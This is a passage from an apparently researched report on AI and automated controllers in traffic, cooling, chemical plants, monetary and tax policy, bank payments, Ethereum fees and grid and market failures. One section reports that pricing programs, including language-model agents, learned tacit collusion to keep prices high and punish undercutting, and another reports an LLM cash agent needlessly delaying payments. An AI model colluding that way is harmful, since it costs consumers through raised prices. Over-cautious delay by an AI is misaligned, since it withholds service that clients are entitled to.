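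*Evaluating the Impacts of I-24 Smart Corridor Strategies* (Gu and Han, 2025), a University of Tennessee evaluation that the department funded, used other motorways to predict how many crashes would have happened without the signs. Rear-end crashes were 14% below the prediction. Secondary crashes fell 18%, from 213 in the two years before the signs to 174 in the two years after, well short of the 50% in the first paper. Gu and Han also report an 18% reduction in suspected serious injuries, but their table lists 34 such crashes against a prediction of 29. The reduction would be right only if the true number were 24.

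Gu and Han found that peak-hour delay per mile rose by about 10% eastbound and 41% westbound, although traffic also grew. Congestion started 20 to 30 minutes earlier and lasted 30 to 60 minutes longer, which they think is probably due to the system's cautious settings. Travel times had already been rising before the signs were installed, and westbound times improved slightly in the second year.

These differences greatly affect whether the project looks worthwhile. The department estimated $4.98 in benefits for every dollar spent, while Gu and Han estimated $1.13. The department counted fatal crashes and savings in delay over 15 years. Gu and Han left both out, assumed a 10-year life and discounted future benefits more heavily. Neither ratio measures the value of the AI alone. The decision-support software cost under $6 million of the department's $74.5 million total, so the AI could be a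 good investment even if the signs were a poor one.

### Later accounts of the system

After a year, the developers reported 70 million decisions and 55 million trips. Their announcement on a research network's website, CPS-VO's *AI-Driven Speed Control System Marks One Year of Safer Roads on I-24*, reported 14% fewer crashes "when the system controls traffic" and 12% more when it was inactive. In the "inactive" periods after March 2024, the AI was still choosing the speed limits but had them at their maximum, so these were not periods when someone had switched it off.

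The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (July 2026) summarises the Tennessee results, and its headline credits the deployment with the 14% reduction. Its data end in December 2024, so it does not show that the learned controller still sets the limits.

### Cooling, chemicals and voltage

The public records of other AI controllers are thinner and come mostly from the companies that built or bought them.

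Google's AI for data-centre cooling at first only made recommendations, which staff carried out. In 2018, Google and its sister company DeepMind announced that the AI was now controlling cooling directly in several data centres. Every five minutes, neural networks predicted the effects of possible actions, and the system selected the action expected to use the least energy within safety limits. A local control system checked each action, and operators could take back control at any time. The companies reported average energy savings of about 30%.

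The announcement's description fits model predictive control with a learned model as well as it fits reinforcement learning, although people often cite this as a success for reinforcement learning. Google researchers also published a predictive controller for cooling server floors that year. The trials by Luo and colleagues, described earlier, grew out of the data-centre work and used reinforcement learning, but the system running in the data centres in 2018 may have used a different method. The choice of method matters less to an owner than whether the saving came from learning at all, which the announcement doesn't establish because it gives no comparison with a well-tuned conventional controller.

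At a chemical plant in Japan, the control company Yokogawa and the plant's owner, now called ENEOS Materials, used reinforcement learning to operate valves on a distillation column that staff had controlled by hand. The AI stayed in use after a 35-day trial in early 2022, and the companies announced its formal adoption in March 2023. It controls equipment directly, but only on one column, and conventional controllers still handle most of the control in the plant.

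In China, developers reported that State Grid's Jiangsu subsidiary installed reinforcement learning software for voltage control in its control centre in late 2019. The software may need a dispatcher's approval to change voltages, so this case is weaker evidence of AI control than the other two.

### Learned settings inside older controllers

Commercial platforms have used learned controllers on a much larger scale, usually for a narrow task. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes a system at Meta that places advertisers' bids while keeping their spending within budget. Meta kept its existing bidding formula and used reinforcement learning only to choose about two dozen numbers in it. It did the training offline and put only the new numbers into service. In two tests against the old numbers, each lasting a week and covering about 50 billion advert displays,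 performance rose by 0.17% and 0.16%. The gains are tiny, but they come from direct comparisons in live operation, which the Nashville record lacks.

Alibaba's system for restocking its Tmall shops is closer to infrastructure. It combines a learned target with an old feedback rule:

order = target stock − (stock on hand + stock already on its way)

The network sets a target stock level, and the system orders the target minus the items already in the warehouse or on their way. If the result is negative, it orders nothing. For example, if the target is 500 items when 320 are in the warehouse and 100 are on their way, the system orders 80. A manager can check the target against expected sales, which would be hard with an unexplained order. As of October 2025, the system covered more than 100,000 products and over a million combinations of product and warehouse.

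| System | What the AI sets | Start of service | Who reported results | Does a person approve each action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interstate 24 | Speed limits on 67 gantries | March 2024 | Developers, operator, a university the operator funded | No |
| Google cooling | Settings of cooling equipment | Direct control by 2018 | Google and DeepMind | No, but operators can take over |
| ENEOS Materials | Valves on one distillation column | 2022 | Vendor and owner | No |
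| State Grid Jiangsu | Voltage control | Late 2019 | Developers | Unclear |
| Meta | Numbers in a bidding formula | By 2023 | Company researchers | Not for each bid |
| Alibaba Tmall | Target stock levels | Full rollout in April 2025 | Company and its research partners | Unclear |

### Advice under the name of control

A single project can contain several of the five roles described at the start. On Interstate 24, the AI decides less than the label "AI traffic control" would suggest. The decision-support software sets speed limits directly, but it only recommends changes to traffic-signal timing on nearby roads. Technicians enter the lane closures that it uses for the lane signs. Its advice on diverting traffic was not yet in use when the department evaluated the project.

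The department calls the learned controller's outputs "suggestions" to the traffic centre, but Zhang and colleagues describe software that posts them after an automatic check. The department also says the system is now learning from real-world data, whereas Zhang and colleagues describe a network trained in simulation, which engineers then installed and refined through software releases. This second difference matters because tests of a controller that keeps learning can soon be out of date.

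Similarly, the Federal Highway Administration's published results for Delaware's "AI-enhanced" traffic management system cover finding incidents, not controlling signals or signs. The system detected 69% of incidents in the project area. It took 14.5 minutes on average, missing its 10-minute target mostly because of delays in the state's existing equipment. These results are useful for evaluating a monitoring tool, but they can't show whether AI should set the signals.

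In water supply, too, forecasting demand and detecting leaks are not direct control, because neither requires the AI to operate a pump.

### Why service records flatter the controller

Operators tend to publish successes and may never report the projects they quietly switch off. Selection also happens within projects. Rawat reports that Alibaba's 2024 pilot, on a hand-picked tenth of its international products, cut the time that stock sat in warehouses by 9.5 days. At full rollout, the reduction for international products was one day. The two estimates used different methods, but a reader who had seen only the pilot would have expected a much larger reduction than the rollout achieved.

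A controller can also affect records by changing what people notice. On a stretch of Interstate 24 with cameras, the traffic centre's database contained 56% of the crashes that the cameras detected over about five months. The Tennessee Department of Transportation found that the centre's detection rate rose by 7% after the signs started, probably because staff could see where limits had dropped. Recorded crashes could therefore increase even if the road became safer.

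The Nashville results are confounded partly because the department chose not to switch the system off for comparison. It did not want to deprive the public of possible benefits. That was a fair reason to keep the signs on, but the department could still have tested the AI by alternating it from week to week with the old rules, which were already running in parallel. Drivers would have had working signs throughout, and the comparison would have covered crashes and delays as well as warnings.

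As in the Darmstadt trial, the results measure the AI and its guards together, so an owner who installs the same AI with weaker guards can't rely on those results. The published override rates help, but they don't show how serious the blocked actions would have been. Lowering an impossible 70 mph limit to 55 on an empty road matters little, while removing a sudden 40 mph drop near a queue might prevent a crash. Operators could learn much more if they recorded the network's choice before masking, each correction, and the traffic at the time, then replayed the corrected cases in a simulator.

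Software updates further limit what the record can show. By December 2024, the team had tested 16 releases, including changes to the learned controller. Months without a serious failure under one release are weaker evidence about the next, especially if the update changes the learned controller. The guards around the AI are simple rules that may stay the same for years, so the strongest long-term evidence from Nashville may be about those rules rather than the AI.

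## Evidence from economic control

Committees and legislatures still set monetary and tax policy, so AI control of whole economies has no service record like Nashville's, and the evidence comes mostly from theory and simulation. That work must also account for the fact that people, unlike a chiller, try to predict what the controller will do next and act on it beforehand.

### Phillips's stabilisers and the Taylor rule

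In 1954 the economist A. W. Phillips, who had trained as an engineer, proposed stabilising production with what amounts to a PID controller. The government would add or withdraw demand for goods according to

policy demand = −(fp × error + fi × sum of past error + fd × rate of change of error)

where the error is production minus its target and the three f's are gains. As in a heated room, only the integral term removed the lasting gap. Phillips found that it also tended to cause cycles, which the derivative term damped. He also allowed for the time policy takes to work, and in 1957 he showed that stability could depend on the exact shape of that delay.

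The best-known feedback rule in monetary policy is the Taylor rule, which John Taylor published in 1993 as a description of how the US Federal Reserve set interest rates. In percentages, it is

interest rate = 1 + 1.5 × inflation + 0.5 × output gap

The output gap is how far production is above the level the economy can sustain. With 2% inflation and no gap, the rule gives an interest rate of 4%. If inflation rises to 4%, the rate goes to 7%. The rate has to rise by more than inflation. If it rose by less, borrowing would become cheaper in real terms and spending would increase further.

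The Taylor rule has only proportional terms. A central bank that targeted the price level instead of the inflation rate would add integral action, because the price level accumulates every past miss of the inflation target. *Monetary Policy Rules with PID Control Features* (Shepherd, Munoz Torres and Saridakis) estimates how far interest-rate setting in the UK, the US and the EU can be regarded as PID control.

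### Lucas, and Kydland and Prescott

In 1976 Robert Lucas objected to the way economists used models to compare policies. They wrote next period's economy as a function F(y, x, θ, ε), where y is the present state, x is policy, ε is random shocks and θ is a set of numbers estimated from past data. They then changed x and held θ fixed. Lucas argued that θ summarises people's decisions, which depend on the policy they expect, so a new policy rule also changes θ. A model that has forecast well for decades under one policy can therefore mispredict the effects of another.

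In 1977, Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott concluded that optimal control theory could not be applied to economic planning if people have rational expectations, meaning they make the best forecasts their information allows. Even if policymakers know exactly how the economy works and agree on what they want, choosing the best action at each moment does not give the best result, because people foresee those choices. Gresham College's *Fine Tuning Out of Control* describes the resulting change in monetary policy, from controlling a known system to playing a game against other smart agents.

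A small example shows both objections. Suppose that each percentage point of inflation above what people expected raises output by 1%. The central bank wants 2% inflation and output 3% above normal, and its loss is

(inflation − 2)² + (output above normal − 3)²

For any given expected inflation rate, the best actual rate is halfway between the expected rate and 5%. People are assumed to expect whatever inflation was in the previous round.

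| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected inflation (%) | 2 | 3.5 | 4.25 | 4.63 | 5 |
| Chosen inflation (%) | 3.5 | 4.25 | 4.63 | 4.81 | 5 |
| Output above normal (%) | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Loss | 4.5 | 10.1 | 13.8 | 15.8 | 18 |

If the bank had kept inflation at 2%, output would have stayed normal and the loss would have been 9 in every round. Optimising in each round eventually doubles that loss. People with rational expectations would anticipate 5% inflation from the first round.

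A learned controller trained only on data from years when people expected 2% inflation would conclude that 3.5% inflation permanently raises output by 1.5%, which is the mistake Lucas described. Once people came to expect 3.5%, the extra output would vanish and the loss would be 11.25. Retraining the controller on the new data would then raise the loss towards 18, as in the table. As with the performative forecasts described earlier, retraining can settle at a stable point that is worse than a fixed choice.

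### Rules, commitment and expectations

The usual reply to Kydland and Prescott is that their argument counts against discretion more than against feedback. A central bank can bind itself to a rule that still responds to shocks. It can also give up the goal that tempts it to create surprise inflation. If the bank in the example aimed for normal output instead of 3% above normal, its best choice when people expect 2% inflation would be 2%, so people would have no surprise inflation to anticipate.

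A program might be better than a committee at committing to a policy. If nobody can change a controller's code, people can read it and calculate what the controller will do. An AI agent allowed to revise its own goal, the highest level in Eslami and Yu's scheme, would lose this advantage. The drawback of a fixed rule is that it also stays in force during a crisis its designers did not foresee.

To answer Lucas's objection, modellers instead have to include people's expectations in the model and let those expectations respond to each candidate rule. Most large central-bank models now do this. But the modeller then has to specify how people form expectations, and that choice can change the result. *Deep reinforcement learning in a monetary model* (Chen, Cont and colleagues, 2025) uses RL for this, with the household as the learner rather than the central bank. According to Rawat, the household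 in an earlier version settled down under some combinations of tax and interest-rate rules that the standard theory of learning classes as unlearnable. Whether a policy looks stable may therefore depend on how quickly and cleverly the modeller lets people learn.

### Interest rates chosen by RL

The most detailed study of RL for interest rates has this weakness in its main test. *Optimal monetary policy using reinforcement learning* (Hinterlang and Tänzer, 2021) fitted two models of the US economy to 80 quarters of data from 1987 to 2007. One was linear, and the other used small neural networks and had 25% less squared error. An RL program then learned in each model how to set the interest rate from inflation and the output gap. Its loss was the average of the squared distance of inflation from 2% and of the output gap from zero.

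They replayed the 20 years using each rule to set interest rates, keeping the historical shocks and the equations fixed. They also tested the linear rules in 11 published economic models, most of which include people who look ahead. The last column gives the average variance of inflation and output in those models, relative to the Taylor rule.

| Rule | Loss in linear economy | Loss in neural-network economy | Variance in 11 other models |
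|---|---|---|---|
| Actual interest rates | 1.91 | 1.91 | – |
| Taylor rule | 1.96 | 7.36 | 1 |
| Stronger response to inflation | 1.93 | 4.41 | 0.85 |
| Stronger response to output | 2.21 | 1.29 | 0.96 |
| RL, linear economy | 1.80 | – | 0.88 |
| RL, linear economy, with last quarter's data | 1.87 | – | 0.79 |
| RL, neural economy | – | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| RL, neural economy, with last quarter's data | – | 1.24 | 0.81 |
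| RL, neural economy, nonlinear rule | – | 1.04 | – |

The nonlinear rule's loss is 46% lower than under actual policy, but only 19% lower than under the best of the standard rules. In the linear economy, RL improved on actual policy by 6%. The linear rule that did best in the neural-network economy did 11% worse than the Taylor rule in the other models. This is another example of the simulation gap, and it would not have shown up without the second test. In those models, the best RL rule had 7% less variance than the best standard rule, a modest but more credible gain. Hinterlang and Tänzer could not test their nonlinear rules this way because the other models are linear.

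The Taylor rule scores very poorly, at 7.36, because in the fitted neural networks a higher interest rate oddly raises inflation whenever output is below normal. Hinterlang and Tänzer suggest that this reflects the 1990s, when output recovered while inflation fell, partly because computers became cheaper. If so, the networks represent a coincidence of one decade as a general feature of the economy, and an RL program trained on them will exploit it. A longer record might not contain the same coincidence, but it would mix data from before and after more policy changes.

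They acknowledge that the Lucas critique applies to the replay but expect its effect to be small, since the Federal Reserve was already pursuing similar goals throughout those years and private behaviour would not have changed much. This is a reasonable defence of the rules closest to actual policy, but a weaker one for a nonlinear rule that sometimes lowers the interest rate when inflation and output are both high.

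The replay also uses figures that include revisions statisticians made years later. A central bank has to act on first estimates, and an error of 2 percentage points in the output gap moves the Taylor rule's interest rate by one point. The rules fitted to the neural-network economy respond more strongly to output, so the same error would move their interest rates further.

Two other comparisons in Rawat's survey are less detailed. Wang and colleagues (2025) tried nine RL algorithms on a linear model fitted to US data from 1955 to 2025. Tabular Q-learning, one of the oldest and simplest methods, keeps a table of the long-run reward it expects from each action in each situation. It did better than the more complex algorithms and a Taylor rule. Khundadze and Semmler (2025) compared RL with MPC in a simulated eurozone of two blocs. RL stabilised inflation, output and debt about as well as MPC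 or better, and it did better when shocks hit one bloc harder than the other. In both studies the rest of the economy followed fixed equations, so nobody in it could learn to anticipate the controller.

### Taxpayers who learn too

Research on taxes has gone further in letting simulated people adapt. The AI Economist, by Zheng and colleagues (2022), trains a government and its citizens together. The citizens learn to work and trade in ways that get the most from their after-tax income, while the government learns a schedule of tax rates that maximises a measure of social welfare. Each side's learning changes the other's problem, which can make training unstable, so the team trained the citizens under random taxes before the government began to learn.

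The benchmark was a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which derives tax rates from how strongly earnings respond to tax. In a one-step economy where the formula gives the exact optimum, the AI matched it. In a game-like simulation where four citizens gathered materials, traded and built houses, the AI's tax schedule scored 8% higher than the formula's on one measure of welfare and 12% higher on the product of equality and productivity. Highly skilled citizens learned to avoid tax by shifting income between periods.

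This deals with Lucas's objection better than a fixed model does, but only for responses the designers made possible. Simulated citizens can't emigrate, hire an accountant or vote out the government. The ranking also depends on which measure of welfare the government maximises.

Mi and colleagues (2024) scaled the idea up to 10,000 households in an economy calibrated to US data. All seven RL methods they tested produced higher welfare than a genetic algorithm and a conventional optimiser, and households again learned to avoid tax. In a follow-up with 1,000 households, the learned policy produced four times as much output per person as Saez's formula and nineteen times as much as the 2022 US federal income tax schedule. No change in income tax could plausibly multiply a real country's output by nineteen, so the figure is better evidence of a fault in the simulated economy than of a good tax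 policy.

Stability is also harder to establish when everyone learns. Rawat finds a classical proof of convergence for only one of the algorithms in his chapter on macroeconomics. For the rest, convergence means that training stopped changing the policy. Curry and colleagues (2022) simulated 100 workers, 10 firms and a government, and found that training could end in several quite different economies, so a government that had seen the result of one training run would not know which economy it would get.

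| Study | What RL sets | Benchmark | Result | Could simulated people adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinterlang and Tänzer, replay | Interest rate | Best standard rule | 19% lower loss | No |
| Hinterlang and Tänzer, 11 models | Interest rate | Taylor rule | From 21% less variance to 11% more | Yes, in most models |
| Wang and colleagues | Interest rate | Taylor rule | Simplest RL method did best | No |
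| Khundadze and Semmler | Eurozone policy | MPC | Similar or better | No |
| Zheng and colleagues | Income tax | Saez's formula | 8% and 12% higher welfare scores | Yes, within the game |
| Mi and colleagues | Taxes and transfers | Conventional optimisers | Better on welfare | Yes, within the model |

### Language models as cash managers

Banks settle large payments to each other through systems run mostly by central banks, and each bank's cash managers decide which payments to send and when. Paying early uses up cash that may be expensive to replace, but delays annoy customers and leave other banks short of cash. In *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, Aldasoro and Desai (2025) tested whether OpenAI's o3 could make these decisions without any special training. They described a situation to the model in a few sentences,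 asked what it would do, and repeated each question ten times.

| Situation | Usual answer | How often |
|---|---|---|
| $10 available, two $1 payments waiting, a possible urgent $10 payment next period | Delay both small payments | 10 of 10 |
| $10 available, payments of $1 and $2 waiting, 90% chance of receiving $2, 50% chance of an urgent $10 payment | Send only the $1 | 9 of 10 |
| How much cash to set aside for three periods, given the costs of cash and delay | $5 | 8 of 10 |

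Aldasoro and Desai conclude that the model closely reproduces prudent cash management. They note that its second answer was not fully optimal, since it neither kept all the cash in reserve nor made full use of the money it expected to receive.

The consistency may also be less reassuring than it looks. In the first situation, o3 still delayed both payments in all ten runs when the chance of the urgent payment was only 0.5%. It accepted a guaranteed delay of $2 in payments to avoid a 0.5% chance of delaying $10, which is an average of 5 cents delayed. That makes sense only if delaying an urgent dollar costs over 40 times as much as delaying an ordinary one, and the question gave no costs. A cash manager who held back routine payments every day because of such small risks would cause a lot of needless delay.

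In the third situation, $5 is the right answer, but the published summary of the model's reasoning understates the risk of having to borrow. It gives a chance of about 0.045%, based on both of the expected incoming payments failing. But one missing payment is enough to leave the bank short when the urgent payment arrives, and the chance of that is 0.9 × (1 − 0.99²), or 1.8%. The mistake did not change the answer, because a 1.8% chance is still too small to justify setting aside more cash.

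In a further test, a newer OpenAI agent completed an online questionnaire about similar situations without help. It tended to ask for a human when a client who normally sent $1–5 million suddenly requested several transfers of $50 million. That is encouraging, but the paper does not report a score or compare the agent with human cash managers or the simple rules that banks already use. Both models are now old, and today's would probably make fewer arithmetic errors. A better model would not fix the test's main limitation, that it contained only one bank.

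As of April 2026, payment agents were still experimental. Payment Expert (2026) reports that a paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) describes how agents that choose payment routes and manage cash could save money and time, and gives equal emphasis to the risks.

### Language models as central bankers

*FOMC In Silico* (Kazinnik and Sinclair, 2025) used language-model agents to simulate the July 2025 meeting of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee. Such a simulation can show whether agents reproduce the committee's decision, but not whether the decision was good for the economy. Tests on earlier decades have the further problem that the models' training data includes what happened next. Researchers could at least let a language model set interest rates in the simulated economies described above and compare its score with the Taylor rule's.

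For now, advising policymakers seems a more natural role for AI systems than setting policy. Central-bank economists already use optimisation to give advice. *A primer on optimal policy projections*, by Dengler, Gerke and colleagues, describes calculations that turn different economic scenarios into policy recommendations. Policymakers can compare several recommendations and ignore all of them.

### Ethereum's base fee

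One economic controller does run without a committee, and it contains no AI. Ethereum is a public network that records transactions in blocks, and since August 2021 every transaction has had to pay a base fee that the network's software sets. The target is for blocks to be half full on average. After each block, the software applies

new fee = old fee × (1 + 0.125 × (block size − target) / target)

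A full block is twice the target size, so it raises the fee by 12.5%, and an empty block lowers it by 12.5%. Ten full blocks in a row, which take two minutes at one block every 12 seconds, multiply the fee by 1.125¹⁰, or about 3.25. Because each change builds on the last, the rule is a form of integral action.

Leonardos, Monnot and colleagues analysed the rule shortly before it came into use, in *Dynamical Analysis of the EIP-1559 Ethereum Fee Market* (2021). They proved that under steady demand the fee ends up within 12.5% of the level at which blocks would exactly meet the target. But they also proved that for any step size, not just 0.125, some pattern of demand makes the fee chaotic, meaning that it never settles and that two histories of the fee can repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and then separate.

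In one of the paper's examples, a block holds 1,000 transactions, the target is 500, and 3,000 users arrive per block. The users' maximum fees are spread evenly between 200 and 230, so exactly 500 users would be willing to pay a fee of 225. From a starting fee of 100, six full blocks raise the fee to 203. The next blocks go as follows:

| Block | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
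| Fee | 203 | 228 | 211 | 237 | 207 | 233 | 204 | 230 |
| Transactions | 1,000 | 193 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 46 |

The fee stays within about 10% of 225, while the blocks swing between full and almost empty. This happens because the users are so similar that a small change in the fee attracts or drives away nearly all of them at once. The swings disappear when users are more varied. The proof guarantees that the fee settles if demand is just enough to fill a block when the fee is low and users' limits are spread evenly over at least 7% either side of the average.

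Chaos has little effect on the average block size. A full block followed by an empty one multiplies the fee by 1.125 × 0.875, or 0.984, so slightly more than half the blocks must be full to keep the fee from drifting down. If every block is either full or empty, 53.1% must be full, which makes the average block 6.3% larger than the target. *Optimality Despite Chaos in Fee Markets* (Leonardos, Reijsbergen and colleagues, 2022) proves that the long-run average can't exceed the target by more than this and never falls below it. The eight blocks in the table average 530 transactions, which is 6% above the target.

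Under this controller, blocks on the real network were on average 2.9% larger than the target at first, and 2.0% larger after Ethereum changed how it creates blocks in September 2022. Both figures are within the proved range. Leonardos and colleagues also found that the overshoot would disappear in a version where the fee changes from a full block and an empty block cancel exactly. A learned controller might reduce the swings between full and empty blocks, but users could no longer work out the next fee from the last block with one line of arithmetic.

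The rule can still fail to control demand if the fee, which is its actuator, becomes too weak. Ethereum sells space for bulk data through a second fee of the same kind, mostly to services that bundle many users' transactions. According to a design document in Ethereum Improvement Proposals, the data fee stops working as a price signal when other charges make up most of a service's costs. If the fee is 1% of the total cost, doubling it makes the service only 1% more expensive, and demand hardly changes.

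People also retune such rules. Base, a network built on top of Ethereum, runs its own version. According to Base's *Configuration Changelog*, it changed its step size in February 2026 so that a block at twice the target raises the fee by only 0.8%, after raising its minimum fee tenfold in the previous two months. Users of a "fixed" controller must therefore trust whoever can change its settings.

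### Pricing programs that learn to collude

Ethereum's users face a single controller, but most markets have many, and each seller's pricing program is part of the environment that the others learn from. In 2020 Calvano and colleagues had Q-learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market, with each program rewarded only for its own profit. According to Rawat's summary, the programs learned, without communicating, to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish any program that undercut the others.

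Punishment keeps high prices stable. Suppose two petrol stations each earn €1,000 a day at a high price and €600 at the competitive price. A station that undercuts the other earns €1,500 for one day, a gain of €500. If the rival then charges the competitive price for two days, the first station loses €800, more than it gained. An AI system can learn this response by trial and error, so nobody has to program it.

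The original programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this. At one price a day, even 100,000 rounds would take 274 years, though a company could do the training in a simulator. But Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer reported in 2024 that pricing agents built on language models soon reached high prices without being told to collude, and that harmless-looking changes to their instructions affected how high the prices went. Dou, Goldstein and Ji found similar behavior in simulated financial markets, where RL traders learned to trade less aggressively on what they knew and so earned more than they would have by competing.

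The effect on a whole economy is less clear. Brusatin and colleagues (2024) replaced some of the 100 consumer-goods firms in a simulated economy with Q-learning programs. When these firms learned separately, they split into groups with different strategies, and their market power and profits rose. But total output also rose with the share of learning firms in every configuration tested, though it sometimes fluctuated more.

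These results all come from models, and evidence from real markets is much scarcer. The best-known study, by Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024), looked at German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. The researchers had no list of users, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in stations' pricing behaviour. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted the software, which fits the simulations well. However, the data do not show what software the stations used, so the rise could have come from simpler rules that match a rival's price.

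### Agents that act alike

Controllers can also cause trouble without learning anything about each other, if they all respond to the same signal in the same way. The 2010 flash crash in US shares involved much simpler programs than today's. For AI agents, the concern is still mostly a forecast. Payment Expert reports the IMF paper's warning that payment agents built on similar models and signals could act in unison and create stress. Aldasoro and Desai list the same risk, along with dependence on a few suppliers and the gradual loss of staff who could do the job by hand.

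The first test suggests how this might happen. Suppose two banks each have $10 and owe each other $10, and each runs an agent that holds back ordinary payments in case something urgent comes up. If either bank paid, the other could pay it back at once, and both would end up with $10 and no debts. If both agents wait, neither payment goes out. Holding back payments looked prudent in a test with one bank, but it causes gridlock when every bank does it. This is more likely because ten out of ten answers were identical, which suggests that agents at different banks would make the same choice.

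Payment systems already have software that finds and settles offsetting debts like these, which would solve the example with two banks, but it can't release payments that agents haven't submitted. Aldasoro and Desai propose putting many agents into a full simulation of a payment system to study gridlock and stress. Such a test should include one run in which all the banks use the same model and another in which they use different models. Comparing the two runs would measure the danger of banks acting alike.

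## Case reports of automated loops that failed

Official investigators have documented cases in which automatic devices simpler than AI agents reacted together and made a disturbance worse, while gridlock among AI payment agents is still a forecast. Relays, fixed rules and ordinary control software caused most of the damage, so these cases are evidence about automated feedback at scale but provide little evidence about AI. They matter for AI because a learned controller on the same plant would face the same delays and work alongside the same protection systems.

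### The Iberian blackout

A blackout on 28 April 2025 cut off all of mainland Spain and Portugal. Full restoration took about 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal. Investigators identified no learned controller in the blackout. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, set up a panel of 49 experts, who published their findings in March 2026. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on those findings, describes the event as the first European blackout caused by overvoltage.

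Voltage on an AC grid depends on reactive power, which is energy that flows back and forth without doing useful work. Coils absorb it, which lowers the voltage, and capacitors supply it, which raises the voltage. A power line does both. As Bialek explains in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (2026), a heavily loaded line absorbs more than it supplies and a lightly loaded one does the opposite, so reducing the flow on a line raises the voltage. Reactive power doesn't travel well over long distances, so equipment near a voltage problem has to correct it.

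Wind and solar plants were producing about 70% of Spain's electricity that day. Only ten conventional power stations were providing voltage control, and few of them were in the south-west, where most of the wind and solar plants are. Shortly after noon, power on the grid began to oscillate. The first oscillation was caused by the control software of a wind or solar plant that the reports do not name. The second was a known type in which Iberian generators swing against those in eastern Europe.

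Spanish operators damped the oscillations by reconnecting ten lines, cutting exports to France and disconnecting some shunt reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power. All these steps raised the voltage, but it was still within limits when the collapse began.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:08 | Oscillation at 0.63 Hz |
| 12:19–12:22 | Oscillation at 0.2 Hz |
| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | Large wind and solar plants cut output by about 500 MW, smaller ones by 208 MW, and net demand on local grids rises by 317 MW |
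| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 MW of generation with it |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | 928 MW disconnects across several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | Protection disconnects the AC lines to France |
| 12:33:24 | The last link, a DC line still exporting power to France, disconnects |

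Spanish wind and solar plants ran at a fixed power factor, meaning they absorbed reactive power in proportion to the power they generated, whatever the voltage. If a group of plants absorbs 20 megavars (the unit of reactive power) for every 100 megawatts it generates and then cuts its output by 500 megawatts, it absorbs 100 fewer megavars and the voltage rises. A plant with voltage control would absorb more reactive power as the voltage rose.

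Once the voltage was high enough, relays disconnected some plants to protect them. Those plants stopped absorbing reactive power and the lines carried less load, so the voltage rose further and more relays acted, with feedback now amplifying the deviation.

The relays had very little margin. Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to run at up to 435 kV, and some plants only had to stay connected up to that voltage. Other plants disconnected too early because their relays were set lower than the rules required or had no time delay.

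The emergency defence, automatic load shedding, relied on the wrong measurement. It disconnected customers when frequency fell, as designed, but those customers had been absorbing reactive power, so disconnecting them raised the voltage again. Bialek adds that blocking the load shedding would not have prevented the blackout.

Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that in the panel's simulations of the Iberian blackout, a larger reserve of reactive power could have stopped the cascade, while more inertia would not have kept Spain synchronized with the rest of the European grid. A better controller would probably have helped too, but it did not have to be an AI. In Portugal, wind and solar plants above 1 MW already help to control voltage, and no generators there disconnected before 12:33:18. Spanish plants could have done the same. According to UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian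 Blackout* (2026), the Spanish grid operator had already identified this gap and was waiting for regulators to approve new rules.

A person could hardly have stopped the cascade once it began, because only 22 seconds passed between the transformer's disconnection and the loss of synchronism. About 42% of Spain's shunt-reactor capacity was still unused at 12:32, but operators had to connect reactors manually and ran out of time. In France, about half the reactors can connect automatically.

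Better advice might have helped more earlier that morning. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) reports more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected voltage control, and warns that rapid switching can outpace the software that checks its consequences. A learned model used as a forecaster or adviser could help by quickly predicting how each switch would affect voltage. This is speculative because the public reports do not describe the tools the control room already had.

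### The flash crash

The selling program at the centre of the US stock-market crash of 6 May 2010 followed a fixed rule. Some of the programs that traded with it may have used statistical learning, but the official explanation does not depend on whether they did. The CFTC and the SEC, which regulate US futures and share markets, published joint findings that September, available in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

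At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a large investor began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures that follow the S&P 500 share index. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a CFTC commissioner's statement on the report, says that markets had been nervous all day about Europe's economy and that buyers were already becoming scarce. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the investor's program sold at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

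Volume was a poor measure of how much the market could absorb. High-frequency trading firms, whose programs hold positions very briefly, bought many of the contracts and soon began reselling them to one another. In one 14-second period, the CFTC and SEC found, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. All this trading counted as volume, so it made the investor's program sell faster. If volume rises from 10,000 contracts a minute to 30,000, the program increases its sales from 900 to 2,700 a minute, even if no new investor wants to buy.

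CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, counted about 1.6 million contracts traded between 2 and 3 p.m. At that hour's average rate, the program would have taken 31 minutes to finish. It took about 20, which implies that volume while it ran was more than 50% above the hour's average.

Duffy (2010), testifying for CME, said that at 2:45:28 the futures price fell by 12.75 points, or about 1.2%, in half a second, on sales of only 1,100 contracts. An automatic rule then paused trading for five seconds. When the market reopened, buyers returned and the price rose by more than 40 points. The investor's program continued to sell for about six more minutes while prices recovered, so its sales alone cannot explain the crash, and the shortage of buyers at 2:45 mattered at least as much.

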